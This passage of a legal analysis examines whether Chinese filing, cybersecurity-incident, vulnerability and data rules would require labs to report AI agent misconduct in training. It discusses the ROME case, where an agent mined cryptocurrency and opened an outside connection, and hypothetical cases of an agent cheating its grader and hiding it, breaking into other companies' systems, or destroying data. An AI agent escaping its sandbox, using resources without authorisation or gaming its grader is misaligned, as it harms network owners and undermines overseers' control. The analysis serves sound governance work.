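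According to its introduction, the standard is meant partly to support filing and registration, and Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large-model filing. Jia Kai, a scholar of public administration, wrote in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that the effect of the standard's non-binding 2024 predecessor would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. The effect of the 2025 standard also depends on how they use it.

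Most of the testing concerns what the model writes. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks and updates it at least monthly. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, presumably so that a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss these topics.

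The 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unhelpful answers. All of them concern the content of a model's answers. A model could pass all of these tests and still tend to break out of its sandbox, because testers type questions and read the answers, and do not see what the model would do with a command line.

The standard does have some requirements on training itself, and four of them come close to agent misconduct:

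| Requirement | Would it bring out an incident like ROME? |
|---|---|
| Regular security audits of development frameworks and code (5.1) | Possibly, if the audit traced the agent's route out of the sandbox to a software flaw |
| Regular checks of the model for backdoors (5.1) | Probably not |
| Monitoring, and prompt handling of safety issues found while providing the service (5.3) | No, because the incident happened in training |
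| Separation of the training environment from the inference environment (5.5) | Probably not |

The standard seems to use "backdoor" to mean a hidden flaw in a model's behaviour, because the remedies it suggests, fine-tuning and machine unlearning, change the model. Those remedies would not close a connection like the one ROME opened to an outside machine. The last requirement separates the machines that train models from those that run them for users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. A lab can fully meet it and still leave its training servers with internet access.

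An assessor is most likely to discover an agent's misconduct in the training records. Under the standard's reference method for checking the requirements in 5.1, the assessor reviews the technical plans and training records for evidence of safety optimisation and backdoor checks. An assessor who read widely in those records might find an account of an agent mining cryptocurrency. But the method does not require a list of incidents, and a lab could show the assessor everything on the checklist without providing such a list.

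### Whether silence would be a false filing

If a lab knows that its model attacked other machines during training and leaves this out of its self-assessment, the relevant penalty is in Article 33 of the 2022 provisions. The article covers providers that obtain a filing by "hiding relevant circumstances", submitting false materials or using other improper means. The CAC or its provincial office must cancel the filing and issue a warning or public criticism. In serious cases it must also suspend the service's information updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is trivial for a large lab, but losing the filing could take its product off the market.

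If the lab falsely wrote that its model had shown no dangerous behaviour in testing, it would have submitted false material. It is less clear whether saying nothing would count as concealment, because Article 33 does not say how to decide which circumstances are relevant. One could argue that a template with a part on model security makes any known attack by the model relevant. A lab's lawyer would answer that a company hides something only if the regulator has asked for it, and that the published tests are about content. The word "obtains" also supports the lab's case, since it suggests that the concealment must have helped to secure the filing.

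The first argument seems stronger if the lab releases the model that misbehaved and says that model's security risks are under control. It is weak if the misconduct came from an experimental model that the lab never released, or from an early version whose behaviour it later corrected. Legal scholarship does not settle the matter. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, writes that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed and that the limits of what must be filed are unclear.

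It is also uncertain whether Article 33 covers the large-model filing. It clearly covers the algorithm filing, which Article 17 of the Interim Measures incorporates by reference. But the provincial review developed through practice and does not appear in the 2022 provisions, so a company accused of misleading provincial testers could argue that Article 33 does not apply. The CAC might then have to rely instead on the general penalties in Article 21 of the Interim Measures.

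### Changes after filing

A provider must amend its filing within 10 working days of the filed information changing, and cancel it within 20 working days of ending the service (Article 24). Under Article 31, a provider that fails to amend its filing can receive a warning and, if it refuses to correct the breach or the case is serious, a fine in the same range as under Article 33.

Discovering misconduct does not obviously count as such a change. If a lab learns in March that its next model has attacked an outside server, everything it filed in January about its current chatbot may still be accurate. If the lab responds by altering a safety measure described in the filing, it must report the new measure to the CAC, but it could probably leave out the reason for it.

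Replacing the model behind a service is a bigger change. Because filings describe architecture and data sources, a new architecture should require an amendment, but another round of reinforcement learning on the same model might not. Formal amendments appear to be rare. The CAC's notice mentions only one changed filing in September and October 2026, among more than 1,200 services, although it may leave out changes to unpublished details. Pi and colleagues found just two entries for DeepSeek in the algorithm registry by November 2025, fewer than the models it had released, so a newly trained model can apparently go live under an old entry.

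GB/T 45654-2025 partly fills this gap by calling for a new safety assessment after an important update (5.4). The company carries out that assessment itself and keeps the records, and the standard contains no instruction to send them to anyone.

### How a filing differs from a report

The five elements of a reporting duty show how far apart the two obligations are.

| Element | Filing under the 2022 provisions | A duty to report misconduct in training |
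|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of public services with public opinion attributes, and some technical supporters | The lab, or whoever runs the agent |
| Trigger | The start of a service, a change in filed information or the end of the service | A particular event, such as an agent's escape from its sandbox |
| Stage | Around launch and afterwards | Training |
| Recipient and deadline | CAC; ten working days from the launch or change | A named authority, within a set time of the event or its discovery |
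| Penalty | Warning, fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or cancellation of a dishonest filing | A penalty for staying silent about the event |

The 2022 provisions contain one duty to report an event, in Article 9, but it applies to illegal information, as does the duty in Article 14 of the Interim Measures. Article 7 requires companies to have a system for responding to security incidents but, like its counterpart in the deep synthesis provisions, does not require them to notify anyone outside the company.

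### Whether the release gate makes reports unnecessary

Some observers think China's control over releases already prepares it for more dangerous models. The trade publication Compliance Week expressed this view in the title of *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). Mythos is a model by the American developer Anthropic. If the state examines every model before the public can use it, a separate duty to report training incidents may look redundant.

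A regulator that can withhold approval has more leverage than one that only receives reports, and it can use that leverage before any user is at risk. The consultations with provincial officials are informal, so an official can ask about almost anything, including how the model behaved in training, and a company that wants to launch soon has good reason to answer. Under Article 28 of the 2022 provisions, the authorities can also assess algorithms already in service themselves, and providers must keep network records and supply technical support.

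As with inspections, though, officials have to know what to ask, and an applicant has little reason to volunteer an incident that might delay its approval. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each successfully registered algorithm, so disclosure could sometimes put money at risk too. They also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed technical submissions. Test accounts would not help much either, because they show how the model answers questions now, while the evidence of an attack during training is in the lab's logs.

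Timing is the larger problem. A lab may train a model for months before it applies for approval, and by then the owner of a machine that the agent broke into has lost the chance to respond quickly. The lab may never submit models that it abandons or uses only internally. The approval process gives the state strong power to demand information about a product without ensuring that anyone tells it about an incident.

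### The four cases

In case 1, the model cheats its grader in training and hides the fact, but this would not make it fail any of the standard's content tests. The lab might mention the cheating in its self-assessment as a risk it had dealt with, but the published requirements do not clearly oblige it to.

In cases 2 and 3, no filing is due until a company offers a service to the public, because the research exclusion keeps earlier work outside the Interim Measures. If Alibaba had later launched a public service based on ROME, its self-assessment would have been the natural place to mention the mining and the outside connection, and omitting them would have carried some risk under Article 33. The risk would be greater in case 3, because a break-in at another company is much harder to dismiss as irrelevant to a model's security. The CAC would still learn of the break-in only when the lab was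 ready to launch.

In case 4, the provider has already filed with the CAC. It must amend the filing only if it responds to the misconduct by changing something the filing describes, such as a function or a safeguard.

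## Cybersecurity incidents: the one-hour and four-hour reporting rules

Chinese law requires anyone who runs a network, including a lab that has never offered a service to the public, to report serious cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法), in effect since 1 November 2025, set a deadline of one hour for incidents affecting critical infrastructure and four hours for most others. The Measures do not exclude research, so they are the most likely source of a duty to report dangerous behaviour in training. But they require reports only for incidents above a severity threshold, and the ROME incident probably fell below it.

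### The duty in the Cybersecurity Law

The duty to report comes from the Cybersecurity Law. Article 27, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires network operators to have an emergency plan for incidents. When an incident occurs, they must activate the plan at once, take remedial measures and report to the relevant authorities "in accordance with regulations". Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) describes the Measures as standardising reporting procedures, deadlines and contents without creating new substantive obligations. A lab therefore could not easily object that the CAC had created the duty without a basis in law.

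Article 76 of the law defines a network as a system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information according to certain rules. A cluster of training servers fits this definition, so its owner is a network operator even if it has no customers. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, expects "network operator" to cover a wide range of companies, whatever their industry.

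The law also has a new article on AI, Article 20. It was part of a 14-article amendment that legislators adopted in October 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Under the article, the state supports AI research, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision.

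All of these are tasks for the state. *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), written by a Beijing law firm for Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, reads Article 20 as a statement of principle that places no direct legal duty on companies. Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, likewise found no implementing mechanism in Article 20, but expected more specific rules to follow. None of the law's penalty provisions mentions Article 20. A lab that kept quiet about a dangerous agent would therefore be very unlikely to break Article 20, though it could break Article 27.

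### The definition of an incident

Article 12 of the Measures defines a cybersecurity incident by its cause, the harm it does and its wider effect. All three must be present.

The listed causes are human factors, attacks on the network, vulnerabilities or hidden dangers in it, software or hardware defects or failures, and force majeure. Zhong Lun's translation ends with "or other factors", so the list is not exhaustive. An operator may therefore have to report an accident as well as an attack, even if it has not found an intruder.

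The harm must be to networks and information systems, or to the data and business applications in them. The Measures do not define harm, but the Cybersecurity Law's definition of cybersecurity offers some guidance. It includes preventing intrusion, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents, and keeping data intact, confidential and available. Taking over a server without permission could therefore count as harm to a network even if nothing is broken.

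The event must also have an adverse effect on the state, society or the economy. Zhong Lun's English version uses "or" in this list, while CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a translation of all 14 articles, uses "and". "Or" makes better sense, because the grading guide attached to the Measures treats a large enough economic loss as sufficient by itself.

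This definition excludes a pure near miss, because without harm there is no incident to grade.

### The four levels of severity

The annex to the Measures sorts incidents into four levels: general, relatively large, major and particularly major. The CAC drew on the national standard GB/T 20986-2023 when writing the annex, according to official answers to journalists that Huanqiu (2025) republished. The standard is only recommended, but the thresholds bind operators because they are in the annex.

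English names for the levels vary between law firms' summaries. "Major" is the second-highest level in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), but the third-highest in Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025). The thresholds below use Morgan Lewis' names and figures. Meeting any one threshold for a level is generally enough to put an incident at that level.

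| Type of effect | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information leaked | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Critical infrastructure down entirely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure down | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
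| Government or key news website unreachable | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Utilities, transport, medical care, shopping or other daily life disrupted | 30% of a city-level region, or 100,000 people | 50% of a city-level region | 50% of a province, or 10 million people |
| Illegal content spread through a hacked site | 30 minutes on the homepage, 1,000 shares or 10,000 views | 2 hours, 10,000 shares or 100,000 views | 6 hours, 100,000 shares or 1 million views |

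Morgan Lewis also gives 10 million people as the threshold for major disruptions of daily life, but this repeats the figure for the top level and is probably a mistake. JETRO puts the lowest thresholds for critical infrastructure at 30 minutes and two hours, while Morgan Lewis and Mayer Brown both give 10 and 30 minutes. The website thresholds vary with the rank of the body that runs the site.

The annex deals separately with "important data" and "core data", legal categories for data whose loss could endanger national security or other public interests. Mayer Brown reads it as classing any leak or theft of important data as at least a "relatively large" incident. In Morgan Lewis' and Zhong Lun's versions, the leak must also pose a serious or relatively serious threat to national security and social stability.

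Each of the three upper levels ends with a catch-all. For example, an incident is relatively large if it poses a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, economic development or the public interest, or has a relatively serious impact on them. An event must do some harm to count as an incident, but because the catch-all covers threats as well as impact, what an AI agent's actions might have led to can then raise the incident's level.

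### Whether general incidents are reportable

Law firms' summaries can give different impressions of whether general incidents, the lowest level, must be reported. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) first describes a duty to report any incident that meets the definition, then applies the four-hour deadline only to the top three levels, so a reader could conclude that general incidents must also be reported, but without a deadline. Morgan Lewis, Zhong Lun and JETRO all exclude general incidents, and Yin and colleagues also put the reporting threshold at the level above.

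The text supports the narrower reading. Article 4 requires operators to compare an incident with the grading guide and report it if it is relatively large or worse. Article 2 contains a broader-sounding duty to report incidents, but they must be reported under the Measures, which set no recipient or deadline for a general incident. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's top cyber regulator is planning to request companies in China to report cybersecurity incidents* shows that the CAC's 2023 draft already graded incidents from "relatively large" upwards.

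JETRO's copy of the official report form has a box for "general" incidents, but this does not make reporting them compulsory. An operator has to give a provisional level when it may know little about what happened, and it can also report a small incident voluntarily.

Mayer Brown notes that an industry's own rules may require reports of smaller incidents. Separately, Article 4 requires an operator that suspects illegal or criminal activity to report promptly to the public security authorities (the police). This clause has no threshold of its own. A lawyer could argue that it applies only to larger incidents, because it comes at the end of an article about them, but Zhong Lun and Bird & Bird state it without that limit.

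### Deadlines and contents

Most labs would have to report to their provincial cyberspace office within four hours. If the incident is major or particularly major, that office must then inform the national CAC within an hour.

Operators must report incidents affecting critical information infrastructure to the police and the department that oversees its protection within one hour. Under Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law, this infrastructure includes systems whose failure could severely endanger national security or the public interest, in important fields such as telecommunications, energy, transport and finance. A lab's training cluster would not normally qualify, though a large cloud platform might. Central government bodies have two hours to report incidents to their own cyberspace offices.

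Clifford Chance counts the four hours from when the incident occurs. Bird & Bird counts them from when the operator discovers or learns of it, and Zhong Lun and Inside Privacy also count from discovery. CBL Translations' version of Article 4 supports counting from discovery, because it tells operators to grade an incident "upon becoming aware" of it. Counting from when the incident occurs would also make many deadlines impossible to meet, since a company may discover a break-in weeks later.

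Article 7 lists what the report must contain:

- the organisation's name and basic information about the systems involved
- when and where the incident happened or came to light, its type and level, its effects, and the measures taken so far
- how the incident may develop and what further harm it could do
- a preliminary analysis of the cause
- leads for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, attack paths and vulnerabilities
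- planned next steps and any request for help
- the steps taken to preserve the scene.

For ransomware attacks, the operator must also give details of the ransom demand.

An operator that cannot yet judge the cause, impact or likely development can send the first two items and supply the rest later. A team that is unsure of the cause, as ROME's was at first, must still report on time if the event is serious enough. Summaries give different deadlines for the remaining details. CBL Translations gives 24 hours, JETRO and Inside Privacy give 72, and Mayer Brown and Zhong Lun say only that they must be sent promptly. JETRO's copy of the form includes a note with the 72-hour limit, which may be the source of that figure.

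Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must submit a full analysis of its causes, the harm, who was responsible and what has changed. If an agent misbehaved in training, this analysis would probably be the most useful document, because four hours is rarely enough to explain why a model did something.

The form's boxes for incident type include malicious programs, cyberattacks, equipment failure, operations that break the rules, hidden security risks, abnormal events and "other". There is no box for AI agents. A lab could report an agent's conduct under several of the existing boxes, so the CAC might not be able to count such cases even if labs reported every one.

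### Penalties for silence

The Measures refer to existing laws for penalties. Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law sets the penalties for breaching Article 27.

| Result of the breach | Penalty for the company | Fine for individuals responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No harm to cybersecurity | Order to correct and a warning; possible fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
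| Severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

Before 2026, a first violation that caused no harm did not bring a fine. The Beijing police's penalty scale for the old law, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, sets an order to correct and a warning for such cases. Even now, a lab whose failure to report caused no further harm would risk a fine of at most 50,000 yuan (about $7,400). The higher fines are more of a deterrent, especially for the individuals who would have to pay them.

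Article 10 of the Measures sets heavier penalties for late, missing, false or concealed reports that lead to serious harm. Under Article 11, an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported in time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This leniency matters to a lab whose agent has caused damage, because the report may also reveal weak security for which the lab could be liable.

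### ROME as a cybersecurity incident

A report on ROME was due only if a network operator was involved; the incident harmed a network, data or applications; its cause fell within the definition; and its effect was serious enough to pass the threshold.

The case involved a network operator, because somebody owned or managed the servers on which ROME was training. It does not matter that the agent was a research project. It is harder to say whether the duty to report fell on the research teams' company or on Alibaba Cloud, whose firewall raised the alarm. Under Article 5, operators must require their security and maintenance contractors to tell them about incidents. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* explains that the primary duty to report remains with the company that hired the contractor. If the teams' company ran the training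 environment and Alibaba Cloud only protected it, the teams' company would have had to report. If Alibaba Cloud managed the affected network itself, it could have had its own duty.

The definition does not require the cause to be an attack, and nobody had attacked the servers. One could blame the people who set up the training, a hidden danger in the network settings or a defect in the model. Even if none of these fits well, because the software ran as its developers had built it and the agent is not a person, "other factors" is broad enough to cover the cause.

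The case for harm is that the mining took processors away from training, which made them less available for their proper use. However, no source describes an interruption of the network, lost data or a damaged application. A badly written program can also waste computing power, and engineers would not normally call that a cybersecurity incident. The mining differs from ordinary waste because the agent was using the machines for a purpose that nobody had authorised. The outside connection is weaker evidence of harm unless someone used it, since an opening in a firewall mainly creates a risk of harm.

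The incident was probably not severe enough to require a report. The researchers mentioned higher costs but gave no figure. If a graphics processor costs 15 yuan an hour to rent, a loss of 5 million yuan equals about 333,000 processor-hours, or 1,000 processors mining nonstop for two weeks. The published account describes irregular bursts over several training runs, and a loss on that scale would have been hard to overlook. There is also no report of leaked personal information or disrupted public services. On these facts, the ROME case was at most a general incident, which the operator did not have to report.

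The best argument against this conclusion relies on the catch-all. An official could say that an agent that opens a route through a firewall on its own initiative poses a relatively serious threat to the public interest, whatever the cost of the lost computing power. Wang Lihong's warning about sandbox escapes suggests that at least one senior CAC official might accept this argument. But the warning came in September 2026, and the annex gives no example involving AI. A team applying the guide would have looked at the numbers and probably found nothing to report.

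The police clause might have applied more easily. At first, the ROME team thought that an intruder might be responsible. If that amounted to suspecting a crime, the operator arguably had to contact the police promptly, even though the financial loss was small. The team would reply that a configuration fault was just as likely and that it needed time to investigate. Once it traced the traffic to its own agent, it no longer had reason to suspect an outside criminal, so any duty to report under this clause may have ended.

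Finally, the Measures may not have been in force when the firewall alerts occurred. The paper appeared two months after the Measures took effect in November, but the researchers did not date the alerts. They still had to investigate, revise their training data and write the paper, so the alerts may well have come before November, in which case the four-hour deadline did not apply. The old Cybersecurity Law already required operators to report incidents, in what was then Article 25, but Bird & Bird says that period lacked unified procedures and standard criteria for grading incidents.

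### A break-in at another company

In case 3, an agent in training gets into another company's systems. The harm is easier to establish than in the ROME case, and the incident's level depends mainly on what the agent takes or disrupts. The following examples assume that both companies are in China and that no other threshold or catch-all applies.

| What the agent does | Level | First report due |
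|---|---|---|
| Copies the personal records of 40,000 people | General | None under the Measures |
| Copies the records of 1 million people | Relatively large | Within 4 hours |
| Copies the records of 10 million people | Major | Within 4 hours |
| Takes a small retailer's website offline for 8 hours, affecting 20,000 people | General at most | None under the Measures |
| Takes a large retailer's website offline, disrupting shopping for 100,000 people | Relatively large | Within 4 hours |
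| Stops an entire critical infrastructure system for 5 minutes | General | None under the Measures |
| Stops the same system for 10 minutes | Relatively large | Within 1 hour |
| Stops the same system for 1 hour | Major | Within 1 hour |

The rules set no separate threshold for the length of an outage at an ordinary company. A half-hour outage may matter more than an eight-hour one if it affects far more people or costs far more money. The theft of 40,000 records may still be reportable as a data breach under other laws.

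It is less clear which company has to report. The victim runs the harmed network, so it clearly has to report once it learns of a large enough incident. The definition does not specify whose network must be harmed, so on a broad reading the lab would also have to report, because it operates the network from which the agent acted. The rest of the Measures fits that reading poorly. Under Article 7, the report covers possible attackers, attack paths and the preservation of the scene, as if the reporting company had been the target. Clifford Chance likewise describes an incident's grade as depending partly on its effect on the "affected" operator's business.

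If only the victim must report, a serious break-in could go unreported because the victim never notices it. The lab might know from its training logs exactly what its agent copied, but its own network might have suffered little harm. The Measures encourage other organisations and individuals to report major incidents (Article 6), but do not require them to.

The difference also affects the deadline. Suppose the agent copies the records of 1 million people from a retailer at 01:00 on Monday. The lab's firewall flags unusual traffic at 02:00, and at 11:00 the lab's engineers establish what the agent took. The retailer notices at 16:00 on Tuesday.

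| Deadline runs from | Lab's deadline, if it must report | Retailer's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in itself | 05:00 Monday | 05:00 Monday |
| The company's first warning | 06:00 Monday | 20:00 Tuesday |
| The company's knowledge that records were copied | 15:00 Monday | 20:00 Tuesday |

Article 4 rules out the first row because it makes the deadline depend on awareness. Choosing between the other two is harder. At 02:00 the lab knows only that a training server is behaving strangely and has no reason to think a million people's records are involved. But under Article 7, the operator is expected to report before it knows the full impact, so the lab could not safely wait to finish investigating. The sensible approach is to count the deadline from when the lab has good grounds to think the incident has reached the threshold, which in this example could be any time between 02:00 and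 11:00.

The police clause is again relevant, because Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law prohibits breaking into someone else's network, and Article 66 allows fines of up to 1 million yuan for organisations that do. But the lab would be reporting its own agent. The clause uses the verb 报案, which usually describes a victim or witness reporting something to the police, while criminal law uses another word, 自首, for turning oneself in. A lab's lawyers could argue that the clause does not require a company to accuse itself. They could also argue that Article 29 does not apply to a break-in that the company neither intended nor foresaw.

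The lab might still benefit from coming forward. JETRO quotes Article 32 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which provides for a lighter penalty when an offender voluntarily discloses a violation the authorities do not yet know about. Under Article 33, there is no penalty if the offender has sufficient evidence that it was not at fault, unless another law provides otherwise.

The Measures may not require anyone to report an incident if the victim is abroad. Inside Privacy reads them as covering only incidents within China's borders. A Chinese lab could argue that the harm occurred overseas, and the foreign victim would usually not be a network operator in China.

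### Cheating and released models

The cheating in case 1 is not a cybersecurity incident if it affects only a model's score. DeepSeek's agents came closer to causing one when they tampered with the assignment of data blocks, because corrupted files would count as harm to data. The damage would still have to reach one of the thresholds, and a developer that can restore its files from a backup is unlikely to lose 5 million yuan.

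Releasing an agent makes little legal difference under the Measures, because the duty in case 4 depends on running a network rather than on serving the public. But a released agent is more likely to cause harm that reaches the thresholds, since it may have access to the systems of thousands of customers. Release may also change which company must report. If a customer runs the agent on its own servers and the agent destroys the customer's data, the customer must report the incident if it is large enough, because the customer operates the harmed network. The developer may have the best evidence of why the agent destroyed the data, but the Measures do not clearly require the developer to report unless its own network was also harmed.

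## Vulnerabilities, data breaches and emergencies: duties with other triggers

The CAC's incident rules leave out near misses, but several other Chinese laws can require a company to report before any harm is done if it finds a software flaw, suspects a leak of personal data or sees signs of an emergency. These laws could cover some near misses in training, but none clearly covers a model's tendency to misbehave while the model is still in training.

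| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability Provisions (2021), Article 7 | A vulnerability in a network product that the company provides | 2 days | Platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) |
| Network Data Security Regulations, Article 10 | A security defect, vulnerability or other risk in a network product or service | None fixed; 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest | "Relevant" authorities |
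| Network Data Security Regulations, Article 11 | A network data security incident | None fixed | "Relevant" authorities |
| Data Security Law, Article 29 | A data security incident | "Promptly" | "Relevant" authorities |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 57 | An actual or possible leak, alteration or loss of personal information | None fixed | Authorities that protect personal information, and usually the people affected |
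| Emergency Response Law, Article 60 | An emergency, or abnormal signs that one may occur | Immediately | Local government, the competent department or a designated body |

### The two-day rule for network products

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. In July 2021, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect that September.

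*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sorts the duties by role. A company that provides a product must verify a security flaw in it, fix it, report it to MIIT and warn users if they need to act. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier. Network operators must verify and repair flaws in their own systems, but the review lists no duty to report them. Everyone else is encouraged but not required to report flaws.

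Lawyers disagree about whether network operators must also report vulnerabilities within two days. Yin and colleagues write that they must. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of China's vulnerability databases, likewise extends the duty to flaws in products that a company only uses. The text supports Duan and Xie instead, because the deadline is in Article 7, a list of duties that opens with the words "A network product provider shall" in Mok's (2021) summary, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. A lab that only operates a network therefore probably has no duty to report under the Provisions.

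A provider that fails to report can expect a warning and an order to correct the failure. Duan and Xie put the fine at 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if the provider refuses to comply or the consequences are severe.

### Whether an unreleased model is a network product

The Provisions apply to both hardware and software, and a model together with the program that runs it is software in the ordinary sense. But Article 7 covers a product "provided by" the company, in Mok's translation, and a lab has not provided a model to anyone if only its own developers can use it. The duty to warn users would also have no purpose, because the model has no outside users. The required report also presupposes a finished product, since it must give the product's name, according to *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations* (Paganini, 2021). An experimental version halfway through reinforcement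 learning may not have a name.

The drafting history supports this reading. DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) translates MIIT's 2019 draft, which covered products, services and systems. The title of the final rules mentions only network products. A training cluster is a system, so the draft came closer to covering it.

A lab that lends an unreleased model to an outside tester or business partner has a weaker case for not reporting, because someone else is now using the model.

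### A flaw in software and a learned tendency

When an agent gets out of its sandbox, the sandbox may have had a flaw, and the model may have learned to look for flaws. Engineers can usually patch the flaw, but a learned tendency is spread across the model's weights, and the developer can only try to train it away or restrict what the model can access.

Vulnerability catalogues mainly cover security holes in software. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that failures such as leaking training data look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the definition in CVE, the main international catalogue. NVIDIA supplies AI software and may not want models listed as defective, but catalogue practice is consistent with its argument. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes a weakness in which a language model confuses a user's text with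 the developer's instructions. The entry places the weakness in the product that builds the prompt, and the 19 vulnerabilities listed under it include one in GitLab, a platform for software developers.

At least one official Chinese database includes flaws in AI software. In January 2026, CNNVD, which the Ministry of State Security runs, published an entry on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. According to *CNNVD-202601-3347 Information* (2026), a copy of the entry, some versions of vLLM could let an attacker run any code while a model was loading. This is an ordinary software flaw, and it is unclear whether CNNVD or any other official database would accept a report about a model's behaviour alone.

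Chinese usage of "vulnerability" is not entirely settled. *大模型安全漏洞报告*, a report by the security firm 360 on "security vulnerabilities" in large models, includes poisoned training data, planted backdoors and adversarial attacks. A regulator could cite it to support treating some defects in a model as vulnerabilities. But all three examples involve somebody tampering with the model or trying to fool it, and ROME's mining involved no attacker.

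ROME may not have used a vulnerability. The researchers did not identify one, and an agent can open an outside connection without exploiting a flaw if the network settings allow it. The operator is responsible for correcting a wrong setting but does not have to report it under the Provisions.

### When an agent finds a flaw in someone else's software

An agent in training may find a real vulnerability because its task is to look for one or because the flaw helps with another task. On Duan and Xie's reading, the lab's duty depends on whose product is affected.

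| Where the flaw is | What the lab must do | Who must report to MIIT |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox software that the lab wrote for its own use | Verify and repair it | Nobody |
| Sandbox software that the lab also sells | Repair it and warn users where necessary | The lab, within two days |
| Another company's software | Nothing; the rules encourage it to tell the supplier and the state databases | The supplier, within two days of learning of the flaw |
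| Another company's component inside a product that the lab sells | Tell the component's supplier and fix its own product | The lab, for its own product; the supplier, for the component |

Cary and Del Rosso suspect that companies must also report flaws they find in other firms' code. They point to Alibaba Cloud, which regulators suspended from a partnership in December 2021 because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool. The case does not settle the point, because if Alibaba Cloud's own products contained Log4j, the company was also a provider of flawed products. But a lab would be unwise to assume that "encouraged" means it can safely stay silent.

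Organisations that search for vulnerabilities, which could well include labs that train agents on hacking tasks, also face limits on what they disclose. They generally may not publish a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it, or give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the supplier. A Chinese lab could therefore tell an American software company about a flaw that its agent had found in the company's product, but could not send the unpublished details to a foreign AI safety institute.

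The reports go to people who work on network security. Cary and Del Rosso found that MIIT must share them with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. Cary and Del Rosso warn that the state can use the reported flaws for hacking. Officials who receive a report on how an agent escaped may therefore be far more interested in the flaw it used than in the agent's behaviour.

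### The 24-hour rule for products and services

The State Council's Network Data Security Regulations took effect on 1 January 2025. They bind anyone who independently decides why and how to process electronic data over a network (Article 62), which includes a lab that trains models. They outrank the 2021 Provisions because they are administrative regulations.

Article 10 is broader than the two-day rule. It covers services as well as products, and it applies to "security defects, vulnerabilities and other risks" (安全缺陷、漏洞等风险). An agent that breaks into other networks when it gets stuck on a task could reasonably count as a defect or a risk, even if the code contains no errors. If it endangers national security or the public interest, the company must report within 24 hours, presumably counted from discovery.

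But Article 10 probably does not cover an unreleased model, for the same reason as under the 2021 Provisions. The article opens with the products and services that the company *provides*. The clause on defects does not repeat that word, but it is unlikely to cover everything the company finds, because the same sentence also requires the company to inform users.

A discovery in training could trigger the 24-hour rule in one way. Labs often build a new model from one that is already on sale. If engineers see the new model attack outside servers, then test the older one and find that it does the same, the lab has found a risk in a service it provides. The lab would then have to report the older model, but not the new one.

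Two other articles apply more directly to AI but require no report. Article 19 tells companies that provide generative AI services to manage the security of their training data. Article 18 covers automated tools that access or collect data, which plainly include AI agents. Users of these tools must assess the effect on other services, and must not illegally enter other networks or disrupt services. A company that violates these rules can be fined up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the violation or the case is serious (Article 55). The agents that Tencent ran against Alibaba's map service seem to be the kind of tool the drafters meant. Tencent would have had to assess their effects, but Article 18 did not require it to tell anyone what they did.

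Article 33 comes closer to a reporting duty. Companies that process "important data" must send the authorities a yearly risk assessment listing the data security risks they have found and the incidents they have had. This could include a near miss that put data at risk, but the report might arrive many months later. Holding the personal information of more than 10 million people does not by itself bring a lab under Article 33, because Article 28 makes such companies follow only two of the other rules on important data.

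### Data breaches

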